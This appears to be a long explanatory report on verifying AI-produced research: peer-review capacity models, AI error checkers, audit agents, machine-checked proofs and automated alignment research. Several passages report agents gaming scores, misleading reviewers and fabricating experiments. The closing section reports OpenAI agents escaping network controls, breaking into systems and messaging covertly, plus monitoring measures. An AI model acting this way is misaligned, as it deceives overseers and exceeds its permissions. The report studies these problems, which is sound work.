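Achim proves that once production is cheap enough, making it cheaper still can't increase the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify, and may reduce it. This holds even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Before that point, cheaper production can help, because it makes more projects worth doing.

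Reviewers are volunteers, and in the model they offer fewer hours when each hour contributes less to science, which adds to any loss. Under one simple assumption about how burdensome they find reviewing, the total loss is 2 / (2 − ε) times the direct loss, where ε is the percentage rise in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewing. If ε is 0.5, a direct loss of 3% becomes a total loss of 4%.

In some versions of the model, verified knowledge eventually stops falling because the editor stops trying to separate the two groups and treats all submissions alike. After that, making submissions easier to produce has no further effect. In other versions, treating the groups differently remains worthwhile, and verified knowledge keeps falling.

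If the editor can observe quality directly, the result reverses, and making research easier to produce never lowers the amount of verified knowledge. A reliable early sign of quality that authors can't fake would therefore be valuable. Tools that reduce the time needed for a review also help. Another remedy is a submission fee that rises with project size, which replaces the deterrent that AI removed. A flat fee can discourage people from submitting, but it doesn't make large projects less attractive than small ones. Achim cites a survey of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a submission fee, with a median of $143, and notes that such fees are usually flat.

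The model can't show how close science is to the point where verified knowledge stops growing, and Achim does not estimate this. Achim assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but not easier to check. He considers better checking tools separately, but does not work out what happens if production and checking both get easier. The model also concerns a different kind of failure from errors that get past reviewers. In Achim's main worked example, reviewers never confirm a bad idea, so the harm from poor screening is that good work goes unconfirmed.

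Some evidence suggests that a paper's appearance has become a less reliable guide to its quality. Achim describes a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that sophisticated writing used to be associated with a higher chance of publication, but was associated with a lower chance among manuscripts written with AI help.

Liu and colleagues model reviewers who can also cut corners. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial review. Superficial reviews make work designed for acceptance more rewarding. If authors respond by submitting more of it, reviewers have more to read and a stronger reason to be superficial.

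In a numerical example with values that Liu and colleagues chose for illustration, authors gain more by designing work for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers gain more by reviewing superficially once more than half of authors design work for acceptance. A community below both thresholds drifts towards careful work, and one above both drifts towards superficial reviews and work designed for acceptance. The second outcome has 40% less scientific value, although the number of publications is the same. The example suggests that a short campaign for better reviewing might fail because people would return to their old habits if it ended before enough of them had changed.

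### People and AI models in planted-error tests

Human reviewers miss most errors even without a surge in AI-written papers. In 1998, researchers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, planted eight flaws in a paper and sent it to reviewers, who found about two on average. At that rate, two reviewers working independently would together find about 44% of the flaws. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that in controlled studies, experts have overlooked major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

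Xi and colleagues gave AI models a similar test. They used other AI models to insert an error into each of 713 copies of accepted machine-learning papers, undermining one of the paper's main claims. Five models then listed the passages they considered most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 found 39.1% of the planted errors with ten guesses per paper and 19.2% with three. The other four models found between 19.8% and 35.2% with ten guesses. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

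How people prompt a model also affects how well it finds errors. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 found few flaws when researchers asked it to review a paper, but did better when they asked specifically for errors. Programmers inspecting code likewise found more defects of a given kind when they followed a procedure for finding that kind.

A model's overall verdict can be particularly unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe BadScientist, a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance.

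Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and contradictions between text and results. A first pass lists possible mistakes, and a second removes apparent false alarms. To measure the detection rate, the researchers planted six errors in each of 15 copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of the 90 errors, including 67% of those in mathematics and 56% of those in ordinary text.

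They also checked how often the tool was right. In 60 published papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes. People confirmed 263 (83%) and judged 86 of those potentially serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. Every paper had already passed peer review, so the tool found mistakes that reviewers had missed or let pass. The tool and the reviewers therefore don't make all the same errors. The tool also found the mistakes cheaply, though people still had to confirm them.

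False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. The checker raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, or about 88 per 100. If it performed the same on the outputs in the capacity model, which contain 20 errors per 100, it would find 12 real errors and raise 88 false alarms, so about one flag in eight would point to a real error. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, this would take 17 of the 100 hours available. That is probably a good use of the time, provided people don't start dismissing the flags because most of them are wrong.

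AI checkers can also help authors before they submit. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials of a Google tool at two 2026 conferences, STOC for theoretical computer science and ICML for machine learning. It reports that 35.4% of authors with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This figure comes from authors' own reports and doesn't show how many gaps the tool missed.

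### More mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues then ran their checker on 2,500 published papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Adjusting for false alarms and missed errors raises the estimate to about 6.5, but this figure is uncertain because the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the mistakes in the published papers were minor, and few would count as safety errors.

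The number has risen over time:

| Venue | Mistakes flagged per paper, earliest year | Mistakes flagged per paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (conference) | 3.8 in 2021 | 5.9 |
| ICLR (conference) | 4.1 in 2018 | 5.2 |
| TMLR (journal) | 5.0 in 2022–2023 | 5.5 |

The same checker examined every paper, so the rise in errors doesn't come from a change of tool. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that authors race to meet deadlines and that overworked reviewers catch fewer errors. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had no data on how long anyone spent writing or reviewing a paper.

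The increase in mistakes might instead reflect longer papers. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put their appendices in the main file in 2024 and 2025, which gave the checker more to read. Mistakes still increased when the researchers examined only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. But those pages may have become denser or more mathematical, and 54% of all mistakes were mathematical. The researchers also did not measure the false-alarm rate separately for each year.

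Two comparisons suggest that mistakes don't simply increase with speed. Mistakes per ICLR paper rose by 27% in seven years, while submissions grew far more. And TMLR, which accepts submissions all year instead of setting a deadline, had more mistakes per paper than either conference. The TMLR comparison is also weak evidence, because its papers may be longer or more technical.

Even if haste caused the rise, the figures could not show whether authors made more mistakes or reviewers caught fewer. Running the checker on both the submitted and published versions of each paper would help separate these explanations.

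### Checking the records behind a paper

Many of the errors that AI research agents make, such as reporting only the best of several runs, are visible in the agent's logs but not in the finished paper.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much these records help. They studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, using an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes that no model could have seen in training. They looked for four problems: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

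Both systems used scores that included test results to choose which experiments to report, though neither trained on the test data. They favoured experiments that did well on the test even when training or validation results were poor. Both also sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper.

The researchers then asked an AI auditor to judge whether pieces of work contained such problems. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. In the version published in 2026, which Liu and colleagues cite, these figures were 53.7% and 81.5%. With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. A reviewer who has only the paper may therefore gain almost nothing from extra hours, because the paper doesn't contain the evidence. In the capacity model, λ would be close to zero for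 these errors.

How an agent organises its records also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its instructions, results and code after every step. A separate AI model, the audit agent, can search these records and answer a scientist's questions about them. To test the audit agent, the researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's reports and altered 25 to make the work look better. They did this five times, with different claims.

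The auditor's score was F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that really were altered, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. It scored lower when it audited two other systems, whose records were less well organised. One report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and to evaluate its model. The evidence was in the files but scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

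The same researchers also tested whether audit agents help people. They took a paper about one of the system's projects, which predicted the effects of protein mutations, and planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. They had discarded errors that were very easy or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly assigned to two groups of four, had one hour to review the paper.

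| | Paper and code only | Paper, code, full records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them. Those with it found 14 times as many but still missed about 90%. Putting these rates into the capacity formula gives a λ of about 0.007 without the agent and 0.10 with it. Reaching the 78% detection rate in the earlier example would take over 200 hours of review without the agent and about 15 with it. An hour's work by eight people is too little data for a precise forecast, but both values of λ are well below 0.3.

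The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the audit agent. Its users also had the full records, which the other group did not, so the study can't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the records. The researchers also barred the other group from using any AI tools, although many reviewers would now use an ordinary chatbot or coding agent. Because every planted error contradicted the code or the logs, the test suited a tool designed to search them. The test would not show whether the audit agent could recognise a badly designed experiment with accurate records.

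Audit agents have also helped find errors that nobody planted. One revealed that the protein project had used predictions taken from a download of the test data, despite instructions to avoid it. The researchers went back to the last clean save, blocked the source and reran the later steps. In a genetics project, an audit exposed a step that treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters.

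These tests used errors of very different difficulty, so their detection rates are not a ranking:

| Checker | Material | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the BMJ trial | Paper | About 25% |
| GPT-5, tested by Xi and colleagues | Paper, with ten guesses | 39% |
| GPT-5 checker built by Bianchi and colleagues | Paper | 60% |
| Researchers in the study by Queen and colleagues | Paper and code, one hour | 0.7% |
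| The same study, with an audit agent | Paper, code and full records, one hour | 10% |

The two GPT-5 results differ by 21 percentage points even though both used the same underlying model, so a laboratory can't infer its own detection rate from someone else's test. It also can't treat agreement among several AI checkers as independent confirmation if they share a model or training data, as Liu and colleagues warn.

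### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has a form of checking that can keep up when proofs are produced faster. An author or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The computer applies the same rules to the last line as to the first, and checking five times as many proofs takes more computing but hardly any more human time per proof.

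In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about the proof later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to check that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

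The computer can't check whether a formal statement matches the original claim. For example, a proof that every program of a certain kind is safe would be worthless if a slip in the definition meant that no such program could exist, but the computer would still accept the proof. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. In a small trial of the paper's method, tools proved one reading of an ambiguous claim and refuted another.

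This still saves reviewers a lot of work, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. A reviewer with five hours can spend them all on the definitions and the final claim. But the remaining human work can pile up. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that a month after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 372 families of problems. These were at different stages of checking, and some were later revised or withdrawn. Celik and Al-Hashimi call such a backlog "verification debt" when people start relying on results before they finish checking them.

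Most experimental research gets only part of this benefit, because a computer can rerun the code and recalculate the statistics but can't prove that an experiment measured the right thing.

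## Automated alignment research: measurable fixes and errors nobody sees

Researchers already use tests for some alignment problems, such as whether a model helps with a harmful request disguised as fiction. An AI research agent can work on these problems with little supervision, because a score shows whether each attempt helped. In two experiments at Anthropic, agents outscored human researchers on such problems. Much of alignment research has no such score, and mistakes there are harder to notice.

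### Ten failures with existing tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to reduce, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

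Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code.

The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

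share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps scores 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. If one benchmark shows no improvement, the score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

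For each failure, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents. A capability check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Before each method ran, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

### How well the fixes held up

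The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on the hidden benchmark.

The researchers then tested one leading method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and each still worked. The methods also did better than no training in almost every comparison using Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge scores the worst thing the tested model does.

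These results are good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and did not merely fit the benchmarks. But each hidden benchmark tested the same form of failure as the visible ones. For deception, they all tested lying under pressure, so the fix may not stop a model from lying when someone tells it to.

The capability check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but no single drop was statistically significant, so the methods passed. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, however, so the fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

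*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version dropped that phrase and removed "reliably" from the title. The more cautious wording is justified, because fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve on, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other. Anyone who saw only the first result would have made the safety error of believing that the method worked against prompt injection in general.

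A higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour in conversation either. For two of the failures, the researchers used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
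| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Middle-ranked methods improved the model nearly as much as top-ranked ones. On deception, the top method did no better in the audit than the middle one, and a method near the bottom made the model worse even though the model's benchmark score rose slightly. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers could not tell whether the gains stop or just become too small to detect.

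Optimising a safety score can also damage something the score leaves out. In a larger run, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten failures at once. Their highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined scale, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 had this problem. The best version they accepted scored 22. The researchers caught the excessive refusals because they had expected them and set up a check beforehand, which they could not have done for a side effect nobody had thought of.

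Chen and colleagues also had the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent was optimising for performance on the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

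### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. These people had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 in total. The team turned each idea into a working method and scored it on the same benchmarks.

For all seven failures, the agents found a method that outscored the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not run or revise their methods. An idea that worked on two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third scored zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

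The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure. Even if the methods were equally good, the highest of 150 scores would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer test would give people the same feedback and number of attempts, then compare their final methods with the agents' on the hidden benchmarks.

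Anthropic's summary makes the difference between agents and human researchers look larger than it was. It says agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, but the 85% is an average of the agents' best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead for the agents' best method, which was 20% better than the best human one.

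The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. On a problem with a reliable score, this cheap trial and error seems to make up for a lack of judgement about what to try, but without such a score, more attempts don't show which idea is right.

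### Cheating that the monitor caught

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 attempts. They excluded 39 attempts (2.4%). In about two-thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted unchanged work, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent had tailored its training data to the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer about what a method did. None of the methods reported for the failures came from an excluded attempt.

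The 2.4% includes only cheating that was caught, so the true rate could be higher. The agents, the code reviewer and the monitor all used the same model and may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic believes the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### An earlier result that transferred unevenly

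In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already tried automated research on a problem that resembles supervising a model more capable than its supervisors. A weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

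Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. With about 800 hours of combined working time and unlimited scoring attempts, the agents could search for methods that suited the test, so a trial on new material was especially important.

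The trials had mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they extracted the model's judgements too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do on a larger model.

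The agents in this experiment also cheated. They found patterns in the data that revealed answers without help from the weak teacher, and ways to get information about the answers from the scoring system. The researchers disqualified the cases they detected. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

Some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code worked even on test data chosen to differ from the training data, because both sets contained the same patterns. A hidden test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

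### Research without a reliable score

Both experiments gave agents what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people can still judge some of them well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain exactly how. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

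Expertise doesn't always prevent this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves.

The hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research include judging how much a test reveals, choosing which research to pursue, and combining many results into an overall safety assessment. Chen and colleagues' project required similar decisions, but people made most of them in advance when they chose the failures, benchmarks and checks.

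Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways an error can go unnoticed without any agent deceiving anyone. An agent that learns from flawed human judgements can repeat the flaw, and reviewers who share it will approve the work. Alternatively, every study may be sound within its stated uncertainty, but the person or agent combining them may overlook what the studies have in common.

Errors could spread further once agents design the measures of success as well as optimise for them, because a flaw in one measure would affect every study that used it.

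In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists abandoned the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But in alignment, the first clear sign of an error may be harm caused by an already released model. If that model also helps assess its successor's safety, that assessment may rest on the same mistake.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

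A calculation shows how much a shared assumption can weaken a large body of evidence. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe. Each reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not, and all ten report "safe".

A single report of "safe" is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, ten such reports together are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely if the model is safe.

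Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and if so, each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. The chance of ten reassuring reports is then:

if the model is safe: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

if the model is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

The evidence now favours safety by only about 10 to 1. Ten independent studies would almost never all be wrong about an unsafe model, so nearly all of the 0.035 comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. More studies of the same kind hardly change the result:

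| Studies that all report "safe" | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If q is the chance that the shared assumption is false, the odds from n studies are 1 / (q + (1 − q) / 3ⁿ) to 1. These odds cannot exceed 1/q to 1, however many studies agree.

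The difference could easily change a decision. If people initially gave the model an 80% chance of being safe, ten independent studies would reduce the chance that it is unsafe to about 1 in 236,000. If the studies share the assumption, that chance is about 1 in 41.

If an eleventh study that did not depend on the assumption also reported "safe", the odds would rise from 10:1 to 30:1. Testing the assumption could help more. If testing reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 10% to 1%, the odds would rise to about 100:1.

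These numbers are invented, and in practice q is very hard to know. A group may not realise that its studies share an assumption.

### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make hidden errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect those in AI research to be harder to find. Experiments with AI research agents provide some evidence on each, but leave most of the central claims untested:

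| Reason | Expected problem | Evidence from experiments with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Indirect support, but no direct test |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make errors that people would not think to look for | Some examples, but no test of whether reviewers miss more of them |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same model and training share errors | Agents often choose similar methods, but the extent of shared errors is untested |
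| Research volume | Reviewers have less time, and connections between studies are harder to see | Volume has grown, but its effect on safety assessments is untested |
| Arguments people can't evaluate | Nobody can tell whether a solution is right | Not yet a problem in Anthropic's two experiments |

Chen and colleagues' week-long run showed how optimisation can favour errors that a judge doesn't measure. A judge that scored only harmful behaviour would have favoured the model that refused too many harmless requests. But this is only indirect support, because the judge was an AI model scoring behaviour, not a person reviewing research. The uneven improvement across successive models in Lee and colleagues' test is also indirect support. A direct test would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch in an agent's work before and after such training.

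The best examples of alien mistakes come from Wen and colleagues, who predicted none of their agents' tricks but recognised them once they saw them. Many of agents' errors are also familiar, such as reporting the best of several runs. To find out whether reviewers miss unfamiliar errors more often, someone would have to compare how often they catch human and AI mistakes of similar seriousness.

Evidence that agents choose similar methods is stronger. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed used the same published technique. The researchers also started five agents from different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but most of the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Wen and colleagues had more success assigning agents different directions, which kept their ideas varied and improved their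 scores.

Similar methods don't necessarily contain the same errors, and human researchers may be just as prone to follow one another. The agents' favourite techniques came from papers people had written. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method shared the basic approach of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. Neither experiment measured whether agents' errors are more correlated than those of human teams.

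The growth in volume is easy to confirm. Chen and colleagues' agents produced more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, which is one reason the agents had to write a short paper about each. But reviewers in the experiments were never asked to combine a large body of AI research into a single safety assessment, where overlooked connections would do the most damage.

It is still mainly a prediction that agents will produce arguments people can't evaluate. Wen and colleagues understood their agents' ideas and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. The ideas stopped becoming more complex partway through the experiment, although scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, proposed increasingly complex methods throughout their runs. Wen and colleagues expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only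 for results.

### The case for automating anyway

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith argued that relying only on human researchers could be more dangerous than automating the research. If AI speeds up work on making models more capable while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people may not have time to solve the alignment problem.

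Carlsmith aims only for agents that match the best human researchers. Such agents' work should be easier to check than that of a system far more intelligent than any person. It is still harder to check than a trusted colleague's work, because reviewers usually have better reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get the right answer.

Carlsmith separates research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number improves, as in Anthropic's two experiments. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with new ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this second kind, because experiments on AI models are fast and researchers can examine a model's behaviour and its internal workings.

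Conceptual research is harder because people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith counts strategies for controlling future AI systems as conceptual research, along with at least part of the argument that a particular model is safe. People have a poor record of resolving questions like these, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show.

Carlsmith's main proposal is to automate experimental work first and use it to improve methods for checking conceptual work. For example, agents could run many experiments on debate, in which one AI system argues for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one. If people who don't know the subject usually pick the right answer, debate may help them judge other work they couldn't evaluate alone. Agents could also study how models behave in a very wide range of situations, or test ways to check whether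 a model's stated reasoning is honest.

Automated alignment research would provide much more labour for checking and replication, but the benefit depends on how people use that labour. In the calculation with ten studies, repeating each one a hundred times would leave the odds at no more than 10 to 1 if the repeats shared the same assumption. Using the same labour to test the assumption, or to find a method that doesn't need it, could do far more good.

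People who expect AI-written research to contain hidden errors can also give it less weight. Someone who treated the ten studies as 10-to-1 evidence would not be overconfident, even if the assumption later proved false, so the hidden errors would only make the research less useful. But to discount the evidence correctly, people still need a rough idea of how likely the studies are to fail together.

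Researchers could use problems with known answers to help estimate this. They could give an agent a question that people answered in work published after the agent's training data ends, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but beginners can't. Beginners would evaluate the work with AI help, and the experts' judgments would show how often the beginners were right.

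Training agents on such problems might also make them better researchers, but only if the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues object that people can't measure this transfer directly unless they can already judge the harder work. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests without learning to design a test that reveals dishonesty. If the existing tests are poor, predicting their results accurately is little reassurance.

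Carlsmith suggests studying how skills transfer between levels of difficulty that people can still check. If training on easy problems improves results on moderately hard ones, that is some evidence that training on moderately hard problems will help with the hardest. The evidence is weaker if something important changes at the hardest level, such as the agent becoming able to recognise and exploit its judges' mistakes.

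Bowkis and colleagues also accept that better checking methods could help, but they doubt that existing ones are good enough to produce an overall safety assessment. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into parts that are easier to judge, but someone still has to recombine them, and current methods do not handle correlated evidence well.

They suggest testing the whole process by planting errors. One team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI help to look for them. This would show which errors each review method misses. The test could still leave out kinds of error that neither the designers nor their agents had thought of.

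## Whether errors surface before a safety decision is made

An error that reviewers miss can be discovered later, when another experiment contradicts it or a model does something unexpected. The discovery prevents harm only if it comes before somebody relies on the faulty work to make a safety decision, such as starting a large training run, letting staff use a model or releasing it to the public. Faster research can make both the discovery and the decision happen sooner.

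### A timing model

Suppose that half of the errors surface within m days, half of the rest within another m days, and so on. If the decision is D days away, this share surfaces in time:

share found before the decision = 1 − 2^(−D/m)

| | Days to the decision (D) | Days for half of the errors to surface (m) | Found in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 120 | 60 | 75% |
| Earlier decision | 30 | 60 | 29% |
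| Earlier decision and faster discovery | 30 | 15 | 75% |

The share of errors found in time depends only on the ratio of D to m. A developer that does everything four times as fast still finds 75% of its errors in time, but one that reaches the decision four times as fast without finding errors any faster misses most of them.

The overall share of errors found in time can hide a low share for one kind of error, because some kinds surface much sooner than others. Suppose two kinds are equally common and m is 60 days for both. The developer then cuts D from 120 days to 30 and adds an automated monitor that finds the first kind within minutes but can't detect the second. The overall share falls only from 75% to 65%, but the share for the second kind falls from 75% to 29%.

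The formula also assumes that every error already exists D days before the decision. If researchers make errors at a steady rate over the 120 days, the latest ones have almost no time to surface, and only 46% of all errors surface before the decision. This is one reason to leave time between the last experiment and the decision.

### How long errors went unnoticed

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they left messages in an internal service that stored software packages. That service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表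 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

*The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI's models had access to this message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the break-in. Anyone who studied the agents in those months and assumed they were working separately could have made a safety error.

OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports that in 56% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. These runs lacked the safeguards that protect the public version, so 56% isn't the rate in normal use. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made no such attempts. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

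OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had not previously monitored every training run and every use of a model with tools. Under the new system, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

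The next known escape was detected much faster. On 20 September, an agent on a training task used a gap in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* attributes the delay to a failed kill switch.

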